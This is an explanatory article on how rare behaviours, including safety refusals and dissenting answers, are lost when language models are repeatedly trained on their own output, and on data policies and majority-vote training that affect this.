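# Keeping Rare Behaviours Alive When AI Models Are Trained on Their Own Output

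## Rare dispositions and how self-training loses them

A large language model writes text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and drawing one according to those probabilities. Developers train it first on a very large body of human writing, then on a smaller, more carefully chosen set. Language models now write much of this later material. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites documented cases in which models produced over 98% of the data used to shape a new model's behaviour.

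Self-training means training a model on outputs that it, or an earlier version of it, generated. It is inexpensive and can raise average scores, but it can also make rare behaviours rarer, and the average may not reveal this. Suppose five questions in a 1,000-question test call for a refusal. A model that stops refusing loses half a percentage point, but if it also answers ten more arithmetic questions correctly, its overall score still rises.

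In self-training, the current model generates outputs, usually several for each prompt. Developers may keep all of them or apply a selection rule, such as a vote among the answers, a program that checks them, or a human reader's judgment. They then train the next model on the outputs they kept. One full round is called a generation, and the new model produces the outputs for the next one.

A model trained on its own output can lose some of its dispositions. A disposition is a stable tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances, such as refusing a dangerous request. A model can have this disposition through a month in which nobody asks for anything dangerous, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But training data include only the occasions when a disposition showed, so if it never showed in one generation's outputs, the next model cannot learn it from them.

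### Rare occasions and rare responses

A behaviour can be rare in two ways. One is that the occasion for it is rare. For example, a model might almost always refuse requests for instructions for making a nerve agent, but perhaps only one prompt in 10,000 is such a request.

Suppose a model is asked the same medical question 100 times, and it gives the usual diagnosis in 95 samples and argues for a different one in the other five. The dissenting answer is a rare response, even if the question comes up every day.

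The two kinds of rarity need different remedies. If developers draw 10,000 fresh prompts for a generation, there is a 37% chance that the nerve-agent request is not among them. Taking more samples on the other prompts doesn't change that chance, but adding the request by hand solves the problem. With the dissenting diagnosis, the prompt is already there, and developers need to take more samples on it. With eight samples, the chance of seeing no dissent is 0.95⁸, or 66%; with a hundred, it falls to 0.6%. Adding prompts on other subjects doesn't change that chance.

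Rarity alone does not make a behaviour worth keeping. If a model gets a certain sum wrong in 5% of its samples, that rare response should be removed. A refusal can also be an error, when the request was innocent. A required behaviour is one that somebody has decided the model must show. That decision has to come from outside the data, because the frequency of an unusual answer doesn't indicate whether it is a mistake or the only correct one. Diversity statistics don't indicate this either, since they fall whether self-training removes mistakes or insight.

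For measuring how far a later model has moved from an earlier one, researchers often use the KL divergence (after the statisticians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The divergence from P to Q is the average, weighted by P's probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of P's probability to Q's for each outcome. Swapping P and Q changes the result, and the change is large for rare behaviour. If the original model dissents in 5% of samples and its successor in 0.1%, the divergence, using natural logarithms, is about 0.15 from the original to the successor and about 0.05 in the other direction. If the successor never dissents, the divergence from the original becomes infinite, while the divergence from the successor rises only to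 0.051. The missing dissent counts for almost nothing in the second measure because the weights come from a model that never dissents.

### Three ways to lose a behaviour

Each step of the loop can lose rare behaviours in its own way. Sampling loss occurs during generation, when a finite batch of outputs happens to contain too few examples of the behaviour, or none. This can occur even if nothing in the process works against the behaviour. Population geneticists have studied the same effect, called genetic drift, for a century, and Gilestro compares it to the way rare surnames die out in small villages.

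Selection loss happens when the rule that picks training examples rejects a behaviour more often than the alternatives, even if it wasn't designed to. A preference for complete and confident answers will count against a refusal, which gives the user nothing, and against a dissenting diagnosis that comes with caveats. Suppose the rule passes every usual diagnosis but only half of the dissenting ones, and the next model reproduces the frequencies of its training data. The odds of dissent then halve with each generation. A 5% share falls to 2.6%, then 1.3%, and after ten generations to about one answer in 20,000. A larger sample would not change these figures. Majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer as the correct one, is the extreme case of such a rule.

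Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, compared sampling and selection using a model simple enough to inspect completely, which predicts each word of Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction from the two words before it. Over ten generations without a filter, rare word sequences vanished and the text became more generic. As intended, a filter that favoured continuations likely to remain viable a few steps ahead let the model generate text for longer before it had to predict from fewer than two words, but the text became more repetitive.

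Interference loss happens in the training step. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and the same weights serve many behaviours, so training on one kind of material can weaken a behaviour that the material never involves. For example, training on a thousand good algebra solutions may weaken refusal, even though none of them discourages refusing. Gilestro gives a clean, small example in which two image classifiers started from the same trained ancestor and each continued training on image classes that the other did not see. Each forgot the other's classes and ended with an accuracy of about 0.50 on the whole set. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI models wrote its code and first draft, but researchers have known about this kind of forgetting since the 1980s. Behaviours that are rarely called for are especially vulnerable, because whole generations can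 pass without a single example that would correct the weights.

### Five examples in a thousand

Sampling loss is the only kind of loss that simple mathematics describes almost completely. Suppose the first model trains on 1,000 human-written examples, five of which show a required behaviour. If it learns the frequencies exactly, it shows the behaviour with a probability of 0.5%. It then writes 1,000 new examples, and developers keep all of them. They discard the human originals and train the next model only on the new examples, a data policy researchers call "replacement".

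The chance that none of the 1,000 new examples shows the behaviour is (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The risk is small in one generation, but the next generation starts from whatever number came out, which might be three or eight instead of five, and the draw repeats from there.

Each of the 1,000 new draws has a one in 1,000 chance of copying any given old example, so the number of copies an example leaves very nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. The probability is 0.368 that it leaves no copies, 0.368 that it leaves one, and 0.264 that it leaves two or more. An example's line, meaning its copies and all later copies of them, therefore has a 0.368 chance of ending in the first generation. The line ends by the second generation if the example leaves no copies or if none of its copies is copied again, which has a probability of e^−(1 − 0.368), or 0.531. Repeating the calculation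 with each new result gives 0.626 after three generations and 0.842 after ten. The behaviour disappears only when all five lines have ended, and the probability of that after ten generations is 0.842⁵, or 0.42.

| Generations | Chance that the behaviour has vanished | Expected share over all runs | Average share in the runs that still have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.55% |
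| 5 | 21% | 0.5% | 0.63% |
| 10 | 42% | 0.5% | 0.87% |
| 20 | 63% | 0.5% | 1.36% |

The behaviour's expected share stays constant. Riis proves for the general case that drift does not systematically favour or disfavour any form, and only increases the spread around the average. If a hundred laboratories each ran the loop for ten generations and pooled their results, they would find the behaviour at about its original frequency, but forty-two of them would have models that never showed it. A developer normally runs one loop, so for a required behaviour the relevant column is the chance that it has vanished.

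Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* that training only on the latest model's output eventually gives one token all the probability in a given context, and that each token's chance of being the survivor equals its original share. Our behaviour therefore has a 1 in 200 chance of taking over entirely and otherwise dies out, which is why its average share across runs can stay at 0.5%. Seddik and colleagues describe training only on generated data as a worst case that is unlikely in practice.

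The example applies to both kinds of rarity, but under different conditions. For the dissenting diagnosis, the 1,000 samples are all responses to one prompt, and five of them dissent. For the nerve-agent request, the samples are 1,000 exchanges, five of which contain such a request, and the model writes the requests as well as the replies. If developers instead reuse a fixed list of prompts, the request reappears in every round and sampling loss hardly affects the refusal.

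### Why zero is final on paper and not always in a network

In this calculation, the model's probability for a behaviour is the behaviour's count divided by 1,000. If the count is zero, the probability is zero, and no number of draws will produce an example. Mathematicians call this an absorbing state, one that a process cannot leave once it enters. Riis notes that the argument holds for any model that gives unseen events zero probability.

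Neural networks work somewhat differently. A network computes all its probabilities from shared weights, and the usual final step, the softmax function, produces probabilities that can be very small but never exactly zero. More importantly, a network generalises, so training on refusals of requests about explosives may preserve its refusals about nerve agents through a generation whose data contains no request about nerve agents. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) makes the related point that a word missing from a finite vocabulary's statistics is lost for good, whereas the space of possible images is nearly continuous and a generator can still produce combinations that its training data lacked.

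Generalisation can also make the loss worse. Gilestro ran several kinds of network through the same loop and compared each with the pure counting process. Two sequence generators, one recurrent and one feedforward, gave some probability to items they had never seen, and they collapsed more slowly than the calculation predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs. Trained only on its own drawings of handwritten digits, it went from thirty kinds of digit (ten digits in three stroke thicknesses) to a single blurred shape within fifteen generations.

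Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025), in *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, found no such departure. They trained a small feedforward network to predict sequences that move among 30 states, then repeatedly retrained it on 100,000 samples of its own predictions and recorded when the first state vanished. Across 100 repetitions, these times matched a formula that uses only the sample size and the starting frequencies. The two results may not conflict. With 100,000 samples covering transitions among only 30 states, a network has little need to generalise beyond its data, and networks differ from simple frequency counts when they generalise. Large language models do this constantly, so Gilestro's departures are probably the better guide to them, but neither experiment retrained a large language model on its own output.

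A nonzero probability alone is also unlikely to bring the behaviour back soon. If a network still assigns it a probability of one in a million per sample and each generation draws 1,000 samples, the behaviour will appear about once in a thousand generations.

A behaviour can also decline while a classifier still counts many examples of it. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained an image generator for six rounds on pools of 128 examples that mixed fresh real pictures of clothing with the previous model's output, some of it deliberately perturbed. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. Pictures of other things had shifted enough to fall within the classifier's loose boundary for bags,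 and these replaced the missing bags in the count. The same could happen with refusals if the number of replies that open with an apology held steady while fewer of them withheld anything.

### The collapse experiments of 2024

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave this family of effects its name. It defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which data generated by models pollute the training set of the next generation. In early collapse, a model loses information about the improbable events in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original and usually varies much less. Other authors have since used the term for several different things.

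Shumailov and colleagues named three sources of error. The primary one is finite samples, which corresponds to sampling loss. Second, the network may be unable to represent the true distribution. Third, the training procedure may fail to find the best representation available.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34 on held-out articles. They then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next generation on the results, starting from a pre-trained model each time. They continued for nine generations and repeated the experiment five times. Perplexity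 rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text, but performance worsened only slightly when they kept a random 10% of it.

More and more of the text consisted of sequences to which the first model would have assigned high probability, but the text also developed a tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced. In one example, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The collapsing models still produced unusual text, but it consisted of new errors that had replaced the original rare outputs.

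The experiment's fame tends to obscure its limits as evidence about required behaviours. The model wrote its continuations by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial texts at each step instead of drawing at random. Beam search discards improbable continuations however many blocks the researchers process, so the experiment mixes sampling loss with a strong form of selection. The opening blocks came from the human text in every generation, so the occasions for each behaviour stayed in place and only the responses came from models. Perplexity is an average over a whole text, and nobody measured whether any particular disposition survived.

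### How fast rare things disappear

Shumailov and colleagues showed that collapse happens but left open how quickly. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) worked out the speed for several simple distributions under replacement, and the table above uses their recursion. They found that the number of generations needed to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original data. A word that occurred five times has an even chance of being lost by about generation 13, and one that occurred 500 times by about generation 1,440. They also tested their bounds on word-sequence models of Wikipedia text, generating a million tokens per generation. The bounds held even for models that predict each word from several previous ones, which the proof does not cover. In the network that Benati and colleagues retrained, the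 first of the 30 states took 310 generations on average to vanish, which is more than most developers will ever run.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) explains the slowness by treating recursive training as a random walk, in which the model's estimate takes a step each generation. The sample size determines the length of the step, and the estimation procedure determines its direction and any lasting bias. In the five-in-1,000 example, a typical first step is 0.22 percentage points, and the share starts only 0.5 points above zero. With 100,000 samples per generation and the same starting share, the typical first step shrinks to 0.022 points.

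The walk never stops, however, as long as the sample stays the same size. If each generation estimates the mean of a bell curve with a known spread of 1 from n samples, the expected squared error after T generations is T/n, which grows without limit. If the sample doubles every generation, the total error never exceeds 2/n. More generally, Xu and colleagues prove that an unbiased procedure needs samples that grow faster than linearly with the number of generations, and that a substantially biased one needs them to grow faster still. They also studied a chain that estimates the spread of the curve, where the expected squared error goes to infinity while the spread shrinks towards zero in almost every run. The table shows the same gap between the average and the typical case.

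Collapse is slow when samples are large, but the relevant sample size is the number of copies of the behaviour in question. If a corpus of a billion examples contains five refusals of a certain kind, the sample size for that refusal is five. Seddik and colleagues make a similar point that when there are very many contexts, each gets few samples, so collapse within any one context should be quick. This affects rare responses most, since developers may take only eight samples per prompt however many prompts they have. A network may generalise across prompts and recover some of what each loses, but the theory does not guarantee this.

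When a developer uses millions of samples and only a few generations, sampling loss mainly threatens behaviours with very few copies. Selection loss is a greater concern for other behaviours, because a biased selection rule depletes them within a few generations and a larger sample does not slow this. No similar formula describes loss from interference.

The rates above also assume that each generation trains only on generated data. Borkar (2025), in *A theoretical basis for model collapse in recursive training*, shows that the long-run behaviour is qualitatively different when an outside source also contributes samples, however small its share.

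## Keeping human data in every generation

The outside source in Borkar's analysis can be the human writing that the first model learned from. A developer who still has that writing can put it back into the training set at every generation. Most proposals for preventing model collapse start from this idea. These proposals differ in what the developer does with the generated text and in how much of the combined human and generated text each new model trains on.

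Under replacement, the policy in the earlier five-in-1,000 example, each model trains only on the latest generated batch. Under accumulation, the developer keeps all the data, so the second model trains on the human originals and the first generated batch, the third on the originals and two generated batches, and so on. The training set grows with every generation, and so does the compute needed for training. Researchers have therefore also studied accumulation with a fixed training budget, in which the developer stores everything but trains each model on a random sample of constant size. A fourth policy is to collect fresh human data at every generation and mix them with the latest model's output.

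### Why accumulation limits drift

Suppose again that five of 1,000 human examples show a required behaviour and that the first model writes 1,000 more, eight of which show it. Under replacement, the next model trains only on the new examples, so 0.8% of its training data shows the behaviour. Under accumulation, it trains on all 2,000 examples, of which 13, or 0.65%, show the behaviour, so only half of the new batch's sampling error carries over.

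That fraction shrinks as the pool grows. Let p_k be the behaviour's share in a pool of k equal batches, the first of them human. A model that has learned this share exactly writes a new batch with share p_k + e, where e is the batch's sampling error. The share in the enlarged pool is

p_{k+1} = (k·p_k + p_k + e) / (k + 1) = p_k + e / (k + 1).

The second batch moves the pool by half of its error, the third by a third, and the kth by 1/k. Each error averages zero whatever came before it, so the variances (the average squared errors) simply add up. One batch's error has a variance of about σ² = 0.005 × 0.995 / 1,000, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. Dividing an error by k divides its variance by k², so the variance of the pool's share is

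σ² · (1/2² + 1/3² + 1/4² + …).

Without a 1/1² term, this series adds up to π²/6 − 1, or about 0.645, however many generations follow. The behaviour's share therefore has a long-run standard deviation of 0.22 × √0.645, or about 0.18 percentage points, around 0.5%. Under replacement, every error counts in full, and the standard deviation reaches 0.70 points after ten generations.

The missing first term is the sampling error of the human batch, since five in 1,000 may differ by chance from the rate in human writing at large. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) included this term in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and proved for linear regression that the expected error under accumulation never exceeds 1.645 times the first model's error, while under replacement it grows in proportion to the number of generations. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding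 Model Collapse*, extended the result to a large family of standard statistical models for large batches. This bound means that an estimate from the accumulated pool is always at least as accurate as one from 61% of the original human sample alone.

The behaviour cannot vanish from the pool, because the five original examples stay in it. After ten added batches, however, those five are only 5 in 11,000 examples, alongside about fifty model-written copies. The behaviour's overall share also doesn't tend to return to 0.5%. If the early batches happen to lower it to 0.32%, later batches will on average leave it there, because each new model imitates the pool as it is at that point.

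### Experiments with accumulation

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the policy on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. They used a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. In each generation they trained a new network from scratch and used it to generate a dataset as large as the original. They then measured the network's cross-entropy loss on held-out stories, which is lower when the model gives the actual text a higher probability. The smallest model's loss was 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth it had risen to 2.39 under replacement but fallen to 1.74 under accumulation. They continued replacement to a tenth generation, when the loss reached 2.91.

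The accumulated training set was four times as large by then, which could have explained part of the advantage. To test this, the researchers also discarded all old data but let the generated dataset grow at the same rate. The loss still rose, to 2.18, so keeping the old data matters in itself. They also tried sampling at a low temperature, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. This made replacement far worse, with a loss of 9.85 in the tenth generation, but the loss under accumulation was still only 1.75 in the fourth.

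Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, moved to larger models and to fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia. Each generation added about 12,500 examples, for up to ten generations. Loss on real test data rose when new data replaced the old and stayed stable when the data accumulated. They also repeated the exercise of fitting each bell curve to samples from the previous one, in which replacement shrinks the spread towards zero. They proved that under accumulation the expected variance settles at 98% of its original value with 100 samples per generation, and at 84% with ten.

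The two papers are good evidence that accumulation keeps average performance stable. They are weaker evidence about human data in particular, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories. The TinyStories experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, whatever their source.

Only one of the experiments offers some evidence about rare features. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a series of image generators on CelebA, a set of 200,000 pictures of faces. Under replacement, the generators ended up producing essentially one face. Under accumulation, the faces still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. When given a photograph to reconstruct, however, the model reproduced glasses and hats accurately. The researchers judged this from sample images without counting anything, but the result resembles the difference between the two kinds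 of rarity. Glasses seemed to disappear as a rare response, when the model could draw any face, but survived when the input contained them.

### A fixed budget and a reserved quota

Few developers can let every training run grow without limit. Kazdan and colleagues tested the fixed-budget policy in five settings, including instruction fine-tuning and training on TinyStories. Its test loss was between those of the other two policies and typically levelled off, though at a higher value than under full accumulation. Dey and Donoho simulated the policy over 100 generations for a simple statistical estimate. The error appeared to level off there too, but they could not tell whether it had stopped growing.

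In the five-in-1,000 example, drawing 1,000 examples from the pool adds a second sampling error, so each new batch has up to twice the error variance it had before. The accumulated error still levels off, leaving the share in the pool with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points and the share in any one training sample with 0.31.

The human originals become a smaller share of the data, though. After ten added batches, a random sample of 1,000 from the 11,000 misses a given original with probability 10/11, and misses all five with probability (10/11)⁵, or 62%. After a hundred added batches, the probability of missing all five is 95%.

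The sample will usually still contain generated copies, and the chance that it contains no example of the behaviour is only about 2%. In the counting example, a copy is as good as an original. But a real network may learn the behaviour imperfectly, and the next network then learns from its copies, which contain errors that the originals don't. A refusal that becomes slightly vaguer at each generation still counts as a refusal for quite some time.

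A reserved quota removes the risk of missing the five original examples, because the developer marks them as a separate class and puts all five into every training sample. If the developer fills the other 995 places at random from the whole pool, they bring in additional copies, the next model shows the behaviour more often, and its output raises the share in the pool. After ten added batches, the behaviour would make up about 1.7% of the training sample, more than three times its original share. Drawing the 995 only from examples that do not show the behaviour keeps the share at exactly 0.5%, but the developer then needs a reliable way to recognise the behaviour. The drifting pictures of bags in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues show how a classifier can get that wrong.

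Each reserved nerve-agent example contains both the request and the refusal, so five places are enough. The dissenting diagnosis is harder because its quota has to apply to the responses to a single prompt. If the training set holds eight responses per prompt, a 5% share is 0.4 of a place, and reserving one whole place would raise dissent to 12.5%. The developer could instead include the dissenting answer in two generations out of five, or give it less weight in training.

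### Fresh human data

With a quota, each generation still reuses the same batch of human writing. He, Xu and Cheng (2025), in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*, compare this reuse to bootstrapping, the statistical practice of resampling a dataset, which cannot add information the dataset lacked. If the 1,000 originals contain no example of a behaviour, accumulating data will not add one.

He and colleagues study a loop in which each model trains on a fresh human batch and on the previous model's output. They assume that the older human data are no longer available, for instance because a privacy law limits how long a company may keep them. The developer then has to decide how much weight to give each part. Suppose the two parts are equally large and the human part has weight w. Let v be the variance of one batch's sampling error and V the variance of the previous model's error. The new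 model's error has variance

w²·v + (1 − w)²·(V + v),

because the generated part inherits the previous model's error and adds its own. Once the loop settles, this expression equals V. Solving for V and choosing the w that makes it smallest gives w = 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and V = 0.618v. He and colleagues prove that the same weight is best for several classes of statistical model.

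At the best weight, the error variance is 38% lower than if each model used only its fresh human batch. Equal weights would make it 33% lower, so the exact weight matters little here. It matters much more when most of the text is generated. With ten generated examples for every human one, pooling them gives the human data 9% of the weight and an error variance of 0.52v. Raising the human data's weight to 27% cuts the variance to 0.27v. Developers can apply such weights only if they know which examples a model wrote, and watermarks and detectors can only partly determine this.

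Under this policy, unlike accumulation, errors fade from one model to the next. At the best weight for equal batches, only 38% of one model's error carries over to the next. A behaviour that has vanished can also return, because a fresh human batch of 1,000 has a 99.3% chance of containing it. The table compares the policies for the five-in-1,000 example after ten generated batches, using the best weight for the fresh data.

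| Policy | Human examples of the behaviour in the training set | Chance that the set has no example, human or generated | Standard deviation of the share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | None | 42% | 0.70 |
| Accumulation | 5 in 11,000 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Accumulation, budget of 1,000 | 0.45 on average | 2% | 0.29 |
| The same with a strict quota | 5 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 fresh human and 1,000 generated examples | 5 in 2,000 on average | Under 0.1% | 0.18 |

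Fresh human data are expensive, so it matters what kind a developer buys. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) compares three options for the next training example in mathematics and physics: a new real question, another response to an existing question, and a question that a model derived from existing ones. A new real question was a better use of the budget than another response. With the total number of examples held equal, more responses to the original questions beat model-written questions. Buying new real questions suits behaviours that are needed only on rare occasions, but it does not suit rare responses such as the dissenting diagnosis.

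### The dispute over small amounts of synthetic data

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the results on accumulation. They find that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse, and that adding human data does not prevent it unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Their theory concerns linear regression. With n examples, d input variables, noise of variance σ² and a synthetic share p₂, the test error is approximately

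σ²·d/n + p₂²·c²,

where c² measures how far the synthetic answers deviate from the true ones. Take σ² = 1, c² = 1, d = 100 and a synthetic share of 10%. With 10,000 examples each term is 0.01, and the error is 0.02. With a million examples the first term falls to 0.0001, but the second doesn't move, so the error is still 0.0101. Dohmatob and colleagues call this plateau strong model collapse. With 1% of synthetic data the plateau is at 0.0001, which only a developer with a great deal of data would ever notice.

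They observed the plateau in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In a language experiment, they mixed stories generated by a GPT-2 model into that model's training data and trained new models on the mixtures. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. They expected a plateau to follow but did not report reaching one. They also show that, in their theory, reweighting does not make the synthetic data useful, because the best weight for it approaches zero when human data are plentiful.

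Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that researchers define "collapse" differently and test it under different assumptions. They found eight definitions in 28 papers. For example, the error of one face generator doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who trained it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider replacement unrealistic, since nobody deletes the internet after training a model, and they predict that average error will not grow without limit. Several of them also worked on the accumulation experiments, so they are defending their own results.

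The linear-regression results can be reconciled because the papers compare accumulation with different baselines. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare it with the first model. After ten added batches, the error under accumulation is 1.56 times the first model's error. Dohmatob and colleagues compare it with using human data throughout. A model trained on eleven batches of human data would have about one eleventh of the first model's error, so the error under accumulation is about 17 times as large. The findings of Kazdan and colleagues fit both views, since a little synthetic data lowered the test loss when real data were scarce, and any amount raised it when real data were ample.

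The two sides also assume different kinds of error, and for rare behaviours this is the more important disagreement. The derivation of the π²/6 bound assumes that the errors in each batch are random, so they tend to cancel. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a systematic error that stays the same however much text the generator produces.

Selection produces this kind of error. With the earlier rule, which passes only half of the dissenting diagnoses, dissent under accumulation falls from 5% to 1.7% after ten added batches and to 0.6% after a hundred. The decline is much slower than under replacement but never stops, because every batch under-represents dissent and the human share of the pool keeps shrinking. If the developer instead draws half of every training set from the unfiltered human originals and half from the latest filtered batch, dissent settles at about 3.4%. Keeping the originals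 in a growing pool is enough to limit random drift, but a biased selection rule will gradually eliminate the behaviour unless human data remain a fixed share of each training set.

### Average error and the rare case

A bound on average error does not guarantee that any particular behaviour survives. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for nerve-agent instructions, and the model's probability of refusing falls from 99% to 1%. Its loss on that prompt rises by the natural logarithm of 99, or about 4.6, but the average over all prompts rises by about 0.0005. That is less than a hundredth of the improvement that the smallest TinyStories model gained from accumulating data. An average over tokens would change even less.

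Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguish population risk, the average loss over all real data, from tail risk, the average loss over improbable cases. They are confident about population risk but much less so about tail risk. They expect models to lose some of the real tail, but don't know how much or how quickly, and note that research has not yet linked the data policies to any kind of collapse other than a rise in average loss.

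They also argue that total collapse is remote even under replacement. If the counting process applied to all public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. However, total collapse means that only one outcome remains, and by the rates Suresh and colleagues worked out, rare outcomes disappear long before that.

Human data can also preserve only the behaviours they contain. Doctors have written down plenty of dissenting diagnoses, but human writing has few examples of an AI assistant refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. Developers normally create that disposition with examples written for the purpose, and they need to keep those examples because more web text would not replace them. If only a model has found a certain line of proof, and finds it in one sample out of a thousand, there is no human original to keep, and the developer has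 to recognise the proof among the model's outputs.

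## How majority voting removes minority answers

A developer without an answer key cannot check whether a rare proof or diagnosis is correct, but can sample several answers from the model and choose the most common one. Using this majority vote only to answer a question doesn't change the model, so the outvoted answers remain as likely as before. But training the model on the winning answer makes the outvoted answers less likely to appear in the next vote.

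### Test-time reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs with a higher reward become more likely. In test-time reinforcement learning, the method presented in *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a majority vote determines the reward. The model writes 64 responses to each question. A program extracts their final answers, and the most common answer becomes the label. Responses that match the label receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0. The model then trains on 32 of the responses, and the cycle repeats. The questions come from the test later used to evaluate the model, but the training never uses the official answers.

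The training algorithm compares each response's reward with the average for its group. If 24 of the 32 responses agree with the label, the average reward is 0.75, so each agreeing response is 0.25 above the average and each of the others is 0.75 below it. The update therefore pushes each minority response down three times as hard as it pushes each majority response up.

Zuo and colleagues report pass@1, the chance that a single sampled response is correct. They estimate it by sampling 16 responses to each question and averaging the share that are correct across questions. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, TTRL raised the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

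Pass@1 can rise while correct answers disappear. Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions. On each of 60 questions, 60% of its samples are correct. On each of the other 40, 20% are correct and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Its pass@1 is 44%. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, pass@1 rises to 60%, but the model no longer answers any of the other 40 correctly.

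### A vote among nine

Take a diagnosis from which the model dissents in 20% of its samples, giving the usual answer in the rest. The developer draws nine responses and keeps the answer that has at least five votes. The chance that the dissenting answer wins is

Σ C(9, k) · 0.2ᵏ · 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9,

or about 2%. Suppose the developer holds many such votes and trains the next model only on the winning answers. If that model reproduces the frequencies of its training data, it dissents in about 2% of its samples. In the second generation, the chance of at least five dissents among nine is about one in three million. The model nearly loses the dissent in one round and loses it, for practical purposes, in two. The rule in the earlier example, which passed half of the dissenting answers, would need about four generations to bring 20% down to 2%.

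More samples make the dissenting answer even less likely to survive. With 64 votes instead of nine, its chance of winning the first round is below one in a million. Larger samples protect a behaviour from sampling loss, but under majority voting they only make the most common answer more likely to win.

The result also depends on how the other samples are divided. TTRL selects the answer with the most votes, even if it has less than half of them. If the other 80% of samples are spread over sixteen answers with 5% each, the answer with a 20% share will win most 64-sample votes, and training will raise its share towards 100%.

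### Why the leading answer becomes certain

TTRL does not retrain a model from scratch on the winners. It takes many small steps, but they lead to the same place. *Co-RL* (2026) proves this for a question with two possible answers and an odd number of votes. Let p be the probability of the dissenting answer. Its expected rate of change is

dp/dt = η · p(1 − p) · G(p),

where η is the learning rate and G(p) is the average push from one vote. For a vote among three responses, the push works out as

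G(p) = √2 · p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

A two-to-one vote for the dissenting answer raises its probability, p, by as much as a two-to-one vote against it lowers p. A unanimous vote has no effect because every response gets the same reward. When p is below one half, votes against the dissenting answer are more frequent, so p falls on average. The same argument holds for any odd number of votes, because each split result can be paired with its opposite. Since the average change is downward at every positive value of p below one half, p keeps falling towards zero and the probability of the leading answer approaches one. At exactly one half, the average change is zero, but any small deviation grows.

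*The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to questions with many answers. In the paper's model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the most probable answer gains on every other answer in expectation.

The minority answer's probability, p, falls slowly towards the end of its decline. When p is small, its rate of change is proportional to p², so halving it from 1% takes ten times as long as halving it from 10%. The minority answer can therefore survive many training steps at low probability. It is unlikely to recover, though, because the update penalises it whenever it appears and loses the vote.

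The proof assumes that nothing holds the model near its starting point, but some developers penalise KL divergence from a fixed copy of the original model. *SIMIT* (2026) shows that with a penalty of constant strength β, exact optimisation lowers a minority answer's probability once and then keeps it constant. When there are two answers, the odds of the minority answer fall by a factor of e^(1/β). A 20% share falls to 8.4% when β = 1, but to about one in 90,000 when β = 0.1, which is hardly better than having no penalty.

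### When the majority is usually right

Developers want the leading answer to become certain when it is correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare many rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including majority vote, and conclude that all of them sharpen preferences the model already had. Sharpening helps when the answers the model is confident in tend to be correct, and fails badly when they don't. Performance rose and then fell under every method they tried, and when it fell depended mainly on the original model, not on engineering choices.

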